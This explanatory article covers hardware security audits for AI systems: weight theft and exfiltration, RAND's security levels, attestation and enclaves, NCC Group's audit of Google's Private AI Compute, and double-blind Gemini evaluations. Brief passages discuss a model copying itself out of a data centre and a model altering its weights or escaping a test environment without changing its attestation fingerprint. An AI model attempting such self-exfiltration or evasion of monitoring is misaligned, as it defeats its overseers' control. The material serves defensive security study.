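# Hardware security audits of AI chips, data centres and access to model weights

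## What a hardware security audit examines

In a hardware security audit, an examiner checks whether the chips, buildings and access rules that protect an AI model work as their owner says they do. The examiner may work for a hired security company, a government or the owner. The owner mainly wants to protect the model's weights, and the nature of weights explains much of the difference between these audits and ordinary computer security reviews.

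### Model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. During training, a large group of computers adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can then run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and running costs of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

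RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes of storage. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, fills two terabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because their size makes a secret copy harder to move out. A copy could leave through the main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, or covert channels.

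How long it takes to copy out model weights depends on the speed of the connection. Two terabytes can leave over a link of ten gigabits per second in under half an hour. If equipment at the boundary caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives the defenders some time to notice. RAND recommends such a limit at its stricter security levels. Its experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it incredibly useful, while others thought it ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate work.

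Nobody can undo a theft of weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card and a company can change a leaked password, but stolen weights keep working, and the thief can make more copies. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice. By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Backups and recovery plans matter a great deal in other security reviews but do very little against weight theft.

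Weights start out as files in storage, usually encrypted. To run the model, a server loads them into its own memory and then into the memory of AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split it across several, and data also crosses the cables between them. Encryption can protect the files and the data on the cables, but the weights have to be unencrypted inside the accelerator for the chip to compute with them. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the highest level of protection, would require tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory.

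A company that serves millions of users runs many copies of a model's weights at once, and its researchers may have more. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy, however well the others are protected. The protection on any one copy therefore matters little until the auditor knows where all the copies are.

### From power-on to a signed report

The company that owns the weights often rents the building, and sometimes the machines, so it wants proof that a remote server is the right machine and runs the right software. Chipmakers supply this proof through a chain of checks that begins when the server starts up.

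When a server powers on, the first code to run is firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control it. Malicious firmware is a serious problem because it runs before the operating system and can hide from it. Servers therefore contain a hardware root of trust, a protected part of a chip that holds secret keys and checks the firmware before it runs. In a process called secure boot, the root of trust computes the firmware's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and uses it to verify the manufacturer's digital signature. The server stops if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, the firmware starts and checks the next program in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

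The server also keeps a record of what started. For each program with fingerprint *m*, the hardware updates a stored number *r* by the rule

*r*(new) = H(*r*(old), *m*)

where H is the hash function. Software can trigger another update but cannot set *r* to a value of its choice, so the final number depends on every program in the chain and on their order. Someone who slips in an extra program cannot tidy up the record afterwards.

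Whoever runs the machine still controls its operating system, and the owner of the weights may not trust that person. Many modern processors can set up an enclave, a part of the computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts this memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory cannot read it. Accelerators have their own firmware, and recent ones also have their own root of trust and go through similar steps.

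The owner's computer, perhaps in another country, can now ask for an attestation, which is a report signed by the hardware that states which device it is and what code it started. The request contains a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old answer. The server's hardware combines its identity, the record of fingerprints and the random number, and signs the result with a private key that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that secure boot and enclaves, which they call trusted execution environments, already exist, so some new kinds of check might need only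 a software update.

In attestation, a fingerprint identifies a program but is not evidence of its quality, so approved software with a vulnerability will still pass. The components also depend on each other. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the enclave of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an auditor who looked only at the accelerator would miss part of the protection. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, which therefore don't cover attackers who can open the case.

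*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a scheme from the company OPAQUE. The scheme's public demo used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Such a demo can show that the checking software works, but it provides no evidence about the hardware.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. Most people in this field use the scale from the 2024 RAND report, which sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and gives each class a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report.

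| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
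| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" all or most of the attackers specified for its level, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. SL3 covers two very different threats, such as a criminal gang on another continent and a resentful senior researcher. RAND grouped them together because defending against either costs about the same, so an auditor who wants to confirm SL3 has to check the defences against both.

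To decide what each level requires, the team listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are routine, like cracked passwords and outdated software. Others involve bribery, wiretaps, tampered equipment from a supplier or even a military takeover of the site. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. The team generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it addresses. The experts rated eight vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that considers only criminals could overlook all eight.

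This produced a list of measures for each level, which RAND calls a benchmark. The lists are cumulative, and the number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since a bribed employee can get around even a good firewall.

A security level is a claim that certain attackers would probably fail. Its benchmark is a collection of expert opinion on which measures would make them fail, and RAND wrote that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". An auditor could confirm that every SL4 measure is in place and still not know whether the system would stop an intelligence agency. Some of the experts believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND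 considered SL5 not yet achievable.

By 2026 people were using the scale well beyond its original purpose. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the scale's attacker classes to research know-how, which leaks more easily than weights because an employee can carry it out in their head. Thiergart and colleagues are turning SL5 into detailed requirements, with the aim that AI companies could meet them by 2028 or 2029. Google DeepMind refers to the scale in its safety policy. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company introduced a "Security Level 2+" in April 2026, which consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

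Journalists now use the levels as grades. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below level 3. The difference matters because a company at level 3 can probably stop a crime syndicate, and one below it perhaps cannot. A grade passed on by unnamed people is hard to assess without knowing which measures the reviewers checked and how.

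### How auditors gather evidence

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes existing US government rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified information. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to check compliance with those rules. Its methods also apply to most audits of AI hardware.

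An assessor can *examine* documents, records, settings or equipment, *interview* the people who do the work, or *test* a safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. One example concerns privileged accounts, which administrators use. The rule is that only certain staff may have them, and that those staff use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor examines the policy, the list of administrators and the system-generated list of privileged accounts. If the policy names five administrators and the system lists nine accounts, something is wrong. Interviews with the administrators may reveal undocumented practices, such as night-shift staff sharing a password. For the test, the assessor could log in with an ordinary account and try to do something only an administrator should be able to do.

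Audits vary widely in how much they check. NIST distinguishes levels of coverage, and at the basic level the assessor examines only a representative sample. Sampling is reasonable for 10,000 identical servers, but it can miss a bad machine, and an attacker needs only one. In Ross and Pillitteri's scheme, a finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second can mean either that the safeguard has a problem or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. They also allow a wide range of assessors, including the system's developers and owners, so an assessment is not necessarily independent.

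An auditor can read documents, hold interviews and test software remotely. To check whether a wall is solid or a seal is intact, the auditor has to visit the site or rely on photographs taken by someone else.

### Four questions about one locked room

According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), an assessment is meant to determine whether safeguards are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The design must also be sound, so an audit may answer up to four separate questions: whether the design is sound, whether the builders followed it, whether it has worked over time, and whether it would withstand an attack.

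For example, the plan for a server room with one door might specify solid walls, a badge reader with a PIN, and an alarm that sounds if the door stays open for more than thirty seconds. A security engineer reads the plan, finds nothing wrong with it, and approves the design.

An auditor who visits the site may lift a ceiling tile and find that a wall stops at the suspended ceiling, so anyone with a ladder can climb over it. Reading the documents would not have revealed this, because the drawings were correct.

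The builders extend the wall, and the room now matches the plan. An auditor asks for six months of records and sees that the door alarm was off every Tuesday morning. The site visit missed this because it took place on a Wednesday, when everything worked. In an interview, a technician explains that the alarm was off because deliveries come on Tuesdays and the noise was annoying.

Management stops that, and a year of clean records follows. The owner then hires a tester to break in. The tester pushes a bent wire under the door, hooks the inside handle and pulls. The alarm doesn't sound because the door closes again within ten seconds. The room had passed on design, construction and operation, but the tester got in within a few minutes. The engineer's original yes had covered only the attacks the engineer had thought of.

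A tester who works for a few weeks on a budget of $10,000 has roughly the means of an OC2 attacker. If that tester fails to break in, it is only weak evidence that a state with a hundred people and a year would fail too. Owners can narrow the gap by giving testers a head start, and RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team with access to the design and the code. Even a good attack test does not replace checking the records, because a test on Wednesday would miss a problem that was present only on Tuesday.

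### Security audits and model evaluations

A security audit examines whether someone can steal or alter an AI model. When companies announce that outsiders have tested a new model, they usually mean an evaluation of its behaviour, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. Those results don't show how well the model is protected, because a harmless model can be stored on a poorly secured server and a dangerous one can be well guarded.

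Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates capability evaluations from security testing. Google evaluates whether a model is close to capability thresholds at which it could cause severe harm, and it checks the security of its infrastructure through penetration testing (hired or in-house attempts to break in) and other assessments. The capability results inform the security assessment, because a model that reaches a threshold needs either a recommended level of protection for its weights or a judgement by Google that the existing protection is adequate.

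Evaluations can also create security problems if outside evaluators need a copy of the weights. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware mechanisms could let auditors run a wide range of evaluations without direct access to the weights. The danger that a model will copy itself out of the data centre concerns both evaluators, who can study whether it would try, and security auditors, who can study whether it would succeed. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries this as a distinct kind of insider threat, although the first version of their standard contains no measures specific to it.

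## NCC Group's remote audit of Google's AI servers

In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, a system that runs its Gemini models on private data from people's phones. The largest models don't fit on a phone, so the data must go to Google's data centres, and Google wanted it to stay as private there as on the phone. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promised on the company's behalf that no one but the user could access the data, "not even Google".

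NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) came out on the same day. Google had commissioned NCC Group, a British security company, to review the system, and the report introduces that review. The reviewers thought well of the design but did not conclude that Google was unable to read the data.

### A hundred days of remote work

In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that ten consultants worked remotely on the review for a total of 100 person-days.

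| Phase | Person-days | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (April–May 2025) | 21 | Overall architecture |
| 2, stage 1 (June–September, with stage 2) | 20 | Cryptography: the open-source library behind the phone's connection, and attestation and encryption between servers |
| 2, stage 2 | 44 | The relay that hides users' internet addresses, the log of approved software, limits on outgoing connections, and the source code of the frontend server |
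| 3 | 15 | Writing and checking the public summary |

The 85 days of actual examination equal about four months of work by one person, whereas a crime syndicate in RAND's OC3 class has ten professionals for several months. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Google gave the consultants documents, source code and a chat line to its engineers, which a criminal would not have. Still, the review was nothing like a simulation of a determined attack.

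The architecture review covered everything from the frontend server to the TPUs, but phase 2 did not examine the TPU platform more closely. The phone apps and the confidential computing platform were out of scope altogether. Most of the system depends on SEV-SNP, the feature of AMD processors that the confidential computing platform uses, because it creates the enclaves in which Google's ordinary servers handle users' data.

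There are decent reasons for leaving SEV-SNP out of the audit. It is AMD's product, it also underlies other Google services such as Confidential Space, and a proper review could have used up all 100 days. But other descriptions of the result can obscure this omission. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google "has no way of viewing users' data" because of SEV-SNP, which NCC Group did not examine. Google's own technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), says that an external auditor "has validated" that the system's design meets strict privacy and security guidelines. The word "design" is accurate, but a reader could easily think the auditor validated the machines as well.

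### One request, from phone to TPU

Suppose someone asks their phone to summarise a recorded conversation. Before sending anything, the phone needs an anonymous token, which works like an unnumbered entrance ticket. It contacts a Google issuance server and proves that it is a genuine device, using a certificate that the manufacturer built into its hardware. The issuance server checks the certificate, checks that the phone has not asked too often, and signs the token without seeing it. This is called a blind signature. In simplified form, the phone takes its token *m*, picks a random number *r*, and sends *m*·*r*^*e*, where *e* and *N* are the server's public key. The server applies its secret key *d*:

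(*m*·*r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d*·*r* (mod *N*)

The phone divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*. Google can later recognise the signature as its own but can't tell which phone it signed for.

The phone sends the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two internet infrastructure companies. The relay checks the token and forwards the encrypted traffic to Google. It receives the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request, and it doesn't pass the address on to Google.

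The traffic arrives at the frontend server, which runs in an AMD enclave. The phone has encrypted the request with a public key built into its software, so only the matching private key can decrypt it. Keystore, a separate Google service, holds the private key and uses it on the frontend's behalf only if the frontend presents an authorisation token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues this token after checking the frontend's attestation.

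From there the request goes to an orchestration server, which picks a TPU. The answer goes back through the orchestration server and then through safety filters. At each step the servers check each other's tokens from Borg Prime. The TPU machines have their own protections instead of AMD's enclaves. Their hardware root of trust is a Google chip called Titan, and Google describes the attestation there as "internal-facing".

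A Google system checks every server's attestation, though the outsider's own computer usually does this. The phone trusts a key that Keystore protects, and Keystore relies on Borg Prime to have checked the server's attestation report.

### Eleven findings

Anderson and colleagues listed eleven findings. They rated none as critical or high risk, three as medium, four as low and four as informational.

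| Finding | Risk | Possible result | Google's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on queued messages, and none on attestation data (two findings) | Medium | An attacker exhausts the memory of a program that uses the connection library | Fixes under way |
| Timing attacks | Medium | Someone inside Google matches a user to a request by comparing times | A theoretical risk, because many simultaneous users create noise |
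| No complete record of the connection's opening messages | Low | Various attacks on the protocol, of unknown difficulty | Designing a fix |
| A malicious app uses up a phone's certificate quota | Low | The phone's owner loses access | Under internal review |

The summary at the front rates the denial-of-service problems low overall, although the table at the back rates two of them medium. These don't threaten anyone's privacy, but people who read only the first pages will slightly underestimate how serious they are.

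The timing attack matters most for privacy. When only one person is using the system, Google could link that person's token request to the query that follows. The consultants thought a lone insider could in principle do this, probably without being noticed, although the insider would need a privileged position in the network and heavy traffic would make the attack much harder. Google's reply about noise is reasonable at busy times but weaker at quiet ones. A related finding, rated informational, is that Google and a relay company could identify users by combining their information. The consultants thought a court order was the most likely way this would happen.

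NCC Group did not list some of the more interesting problems as findings. One function in the connection library checks that each successful attestation result belongs to the current connection. If there are no successful results, it still reports success. This case should not arise in normal use, and the consultants called the function "a bit fragile". But a security check should fail when it has no evidence. They also found that a tool for verifying approved software printed back whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a fake confirmation. Google later told them it had fixed the tool.

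The consultants' methods also limit what the review can show. For example, a crashing program can save its memory, including users' messages, to a file, and Google had switched this feature off. The consultants lacked the permissions to check this, so Google shared a screen and crashed three running programs while they watched, and no memory file appeared. But the consultants had to trust the tools on the screen, and they could not feasibly confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. The programs may contact more than 370 services, which the consultants gave a "light-touch" review, and some of the links to service definitions were broken.

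NCC Group's consultants mostly read documents and code and interviewed engineers. They recommended dynamic testing, meaning tests on the running system. Their review is therefore good evidence about the design, fair evidence about the code they read, and little evidence about how the system behaves from day to day or under attack.

### Why Google as a whole could still read the data

The consultants concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. A rogue administrator who controls many servers should still be unable to extract the data, because the enclaves encrypt their memory and the servers connect only to machines that Borg Prime has approved. That would require corrupting Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google has procedures that should stop any single employee from doing so.

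Those procedures don't constrain Google itself. It could have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified frontend server that sends a copy of each request elsewhere, or it could build the TPU with a hidden channel. Anderson and colleagues call this power "logically unavoidable" because the chip has to process unencrypted data and Google designs the chip. They knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out.

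The consultants considered two ways around the problem and dismissed both as impractical. One was fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The server can combine the encrypted forms of *a* and *b* into an encrypted *a* + *b* or *a* × *b* without learning either number. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in theory a TPU could produce an encrypted summary of an encrypted conversation. The consultants judged the best known methods too slow by many orders of magnitude.

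The consultants wrote that any practical AI inference would need unencrypted data for the foreseeable future. This still looks right for a model like Gemini, but it now seems too strong for small models. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presents HEIR, a Google tool that converts trained models to work on encrypted inputs. Its four demonstrations, none of which is a large language model, recommend content, detect credit card fraud, spot network intrusions and recognise spoken trigger words. Kun also reports that costs are falling quickly.

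The alternative is multi-party computation, which splits the work among several companies. Each secret number *x* is split into random-looking shares, for instance *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ (mod *p*), and each company receives one share, which reveals nothing by itself. The companies can add secret numbers by each adding their own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a large model needs an enormous number of multiplications. The consultants estimated that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these techniques can handle. Even a fast version would fail to keep the numbers secret if enough of the companies colluded.

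Users must trust whoever makes the chip, but it doesn't follow that the same company must also run the data centre and check the attestations. A fraudulent token would work even if another company had designed the TPU, because Google vouches for its own servers. Issuing one is also much easier than building a hidden channel into a chip, since it needs only a software change, while the hidden channel takes a design cycle and requires many engineers to keep quiet.

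Apple has since divided these roles. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company now runs some of its private AI service in Google's data centres, on Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and attestation for any component that could leak data relies on at least two hardware roots of trust from independent vendors. The Nvidia chip still processes unencrypted data, so the basic limit the auditors identified remains, but Google could no longer get at the data just by vouching for a modified server. A practical mitigation therefore exists for part of the problem, but it would have required Google to give outsiders a say over its own product, which may be why it didn't count as commercially reasonable.

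### What a site visit could have added

Nobody from NCC Group confirmed that the machines in Google's data centres match the diagrams. An auditor on site could have picked servers at random, compared their boards and serial numbers with the inventory, and looked for devices that should not be there. They could also have followed a technician through a repair, when Google applies looser access rules, and repeated the crash test on a machine they chose.

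The lack of physical testing matters because chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. The rogue insider in the auditors' conclusion is a system administrator who abuses access to software. A technician who attaches a probe to a server is also an insider, but the review provides hardly any evidence about that kind of attack because it excluded the AMD platform and the auditors didn't visit the building. Google says it has strong physical security and machines hardened against physical extraction of data, which may well be true, but a remote review can't confirm it.

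A site visit would not have changed the audit's central conclusion. Finding a hidden circuit in a TPU requires imaging the chip, and inspecting the building would not reveal a fraudulent token.

Repeated audits can also provide evidence about hardware. Apple publishes quarterly reports, each covering the previous twelve months, in which an independent auditor examines how the company sets up, verifies and protects its private AI servers. The auditor expressly gives no assurance about the AI services themselves, so these reports don't replace a code review like NCC Group's.

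### From users' data to weights

The review was about protecting users' data from Google. The auditors' main reservation doesn't apply to Gemini's weights on Google's own TPUs, because Google already owns those weights. It does apply when one company's weights run on another's hardware. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) covers the TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026, which combines Google's accelerators with AMD processors to protect data and weights in use. Select customers will be able to install it in their own data centres. An AI developer who puts weights on such a machine has to trust Google and AMD, which supply the chips, and trust whoever has custody of the machine not to tamper with it. The auditors' reasoning applies in full to these weights because the chips need them unencrypted, just as they need users' messages unencrypted.

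Some of the protection against insiders also applies to model weights. If only approved software runs on a TPU and nobody can log in, an administrator will find it hard to copy weights from its memory. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that a company could keep its weights encrypted everywhere outside such a system. But NCC Group's scope did not include the places where Google stores Gemini's weights or the copies its researchers use, which a thief would probably target first.

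Other protections for user data don't work for weights. The 2025 system discarded a user's data after each task, but the weights have to stay available for as long as the model runs. The relay stops an attacker from singling out one person's requests, but that doesn't hinder a weight thief, because every server running the model has the same weights. The size of the weights, however, makes them easier to protect. A private message could slip out through an error log, which is why the consultants spent time on crash files. Terabytes of weights could not easily leave that way, so limiting outbound data protects weights much more than it protects messages.

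### Letting outsiders check

Google promised in 2025 that it would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. At launch it published only the fingerprints of its server programs, which show which programs Google has approved but not which ones a server is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a fuller check, in which an auditor compares the hardware's signed certificates with fingerprints of public source code, and public logs store both for later. In NCC Group's review, only Google and auditors it had given access to its internal systems could do the verification.

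*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that phones will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If the phones check the hardware's report themselves, it will be much harder for Google to substitute a modified server unnoticed. The audit is probably "Google Private AI Compute, Secure Server-Side Memory", which the security company Trail of Bits lists as related work on *Google Longfellow* (2025), its page about another Google project.

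The same update makes part of the 2025 review outdated. The consultants had considered user data safer because the servers never stored it on a physical medium. Google now plans to store this data between sessions, encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold.

Flaws found in similar systems at other companies show why outside checks are worthwhile. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in Meta's system that would have let an attacker who broke into one enclave reuse its attestation indefinitely on a fake server. Meta addressed the flaw. Apple publishes its server software for inspection, and an outside researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in its private AI service, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla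 (2026) write that Google helped Apple build open-source server software so that outsiders could inspect the version in Google's data centres, though that version runs on Intel and Nvidia chips, not TPUs.

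## The sealed test of Gemini, and what signed hardware reports leave unproved

In August 2026 outside evaluators tested a Google model with questions that Google was not supposed to see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators. Both the questions and the weights were loaded into an enclave on a machine in Google's cloud. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the arrangement worked and where it fell short. The paper is the participants' own account, written by people from Google, the evaluators and the software supplier.

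The pilot evaluated the model's behaviour and did not audit anyone's security. But both sides relied on attestation to keep their secrets, so the pilot is a good case for examining how much a signed hardware report can prove.

### An exam with two secrets

An evaluator who tests a model through the company's normal interface sends the company every question in readable form. If the questions get into training data, even by accident, later models will have been trained on the test. According to Trask and colleagues, Xu et al. (2024) found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Companies can promise, even by contract, not to log the questions, but this doesn't rule out a mistake. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, but it would need a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier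 weights to protect a benchmark.

AVERI, a non-profit that has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, ran the first test. It used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, which cover hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models.

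In a 2024 trial run of the method, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Both this trial and the Gemini test used PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the 2024 trial gave useful feedback but missed the main goal, because neither side had a real secret in the enclave. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside enclaves for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other.

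### How two parties shared one enclave

An enclave usually protects one customer from the cloud operator. Here two parties put secrets into the same enclave, so each also needed protection from the other's code. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would send a balance only after checking the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running exactly that program.

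An AI evaluation is harder, because the code itself may contain trade secrets. Google doesn't want to reveal how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list would allow code to multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but not to open a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list, so the other side knows that the code has no way to send anything out, even though they can't read it.

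The full procedure works like this:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. Its only privilege over the other party is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Each party requests and checks an attestation. The enclave creates a fresh key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report, so that each party's encrypted connection leads to the enclave it has just checked.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, and write their code against those.
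4. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the questions and its own code. All of this travels encrypted, and nothing runs yet.
5. Each party reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on.

In AVERI's test, the result was the model's answers. AVERI decrypted them and its staff graded them.

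The test ran on a single server in Google's cloud with one Nvidia H100, an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. The server's Intel processor encrypted the main memory with TDX, a feature that turns a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer inside a physical one) into an enclave. The enclave ran PySyft, Nvidia's attestation tools and Google's own software for serving Gemini. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements of the chip. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

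A larger model, with two terabytes of weights, would fill at least 25 accelerators of this size. Each party would then have to check the attestation of every machine, and the machines would have to encrypt the traffic between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and took no payment for the work, although AVERI accepts free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind. Nobody published a safety score, so the public can learn something about the method from the pilot but not how safe the model is.

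### Three gaps, all on the evaluators' side

Trask and colleagues list three ways the pilot fell short of the design. All three weaken the protection of the evaluators' questions much more than the protection of Google's weights. The weights stayed in Google's own cloud throughout, and the main new risk to them was that an evaluator's code might copy them out of it. But the evaluators sent their questions to a machine owned by Google, the company they were testing.

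The most serious gap is that some of the code was not inspected. The list of permitted functions works only if the model runs entirely on functions that outsiders can look up. Gemini used some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this and had to take Google's word that the proprietary functions did not copy the questions.

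Another gap is that an outsider can connect a fingerprint to readable source code only by compiling the code and getting the same fingerprint. This is a strong check when it works, because one honest person who gets a different result can expose a swapped program. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints for the operating system of Confidential Space, the cloud service the pilot ran on, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it.

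Google, the company under test, ran the machine, supplied some of the unchecked code, and signed and verified the attestation reports.

In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see them. That assurance is still very useful, because accidental contamination is probably the more common problem, and questions held in encrypted memory can't end up in a forgotten log file. Google also had little reason to cheat, since the test was a benchmark for a small model and Google never published the score. The gaps would matter more if a regulator used the method to decide whether a company may release its best model.

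Trask and colleagues also suggest that the method could help evaluate very capable models. They write that if a model tried to change its own weights or escape its test environment, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because a program that changes in memory after loading keeps its old fingerprint. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed report. A model that found a way to do this could go undetected for the same reason.

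### NCC Group's test of the platform

NCC Group had tested Confidential Space a year before the pilot, again at Google's request. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) reports 34 person-days of work between 5 May and 2 June 2025. The hundred-day review of Private AI Compute consisted mostly of reading and interviews, whereas for Confidential Space the three consultants mainly tested a running system. They attacked its communication with the services that verify attestations, examined the virtual machine's settings, and reviewed the source code of the launcher, the program that starts the customer's software inside the enclave.

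The consultants found no major vulnerabilities. Of the twelve issues they reported, seven were low risk and five informational. Most concern what happens after an attacker has got in. For example, Google had switched on AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, but had not supplied any rules for it, so it restricted nothing. Most programs also ran with full administrator rights. The consultants withdrew two further issues as false positives, one of them after Google explained that a different part of the system makes the check they thought was missing.

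An item at the bottom of the consultants' list reveals more about attestation than the rest. After a successful check, the verifying service issues a token, which the enclave presents to get access to data. The consultants wrote a program that sent its token out of the enclave, then used that token on an ordinary computer elsewhere to obtain valid credentials for Google's cloud. They rated this informational, and an approved program should not give away its token, but the test showed that anyone who holds the token can use it. They recommended that Google accept a token only from the machine it was issued to.

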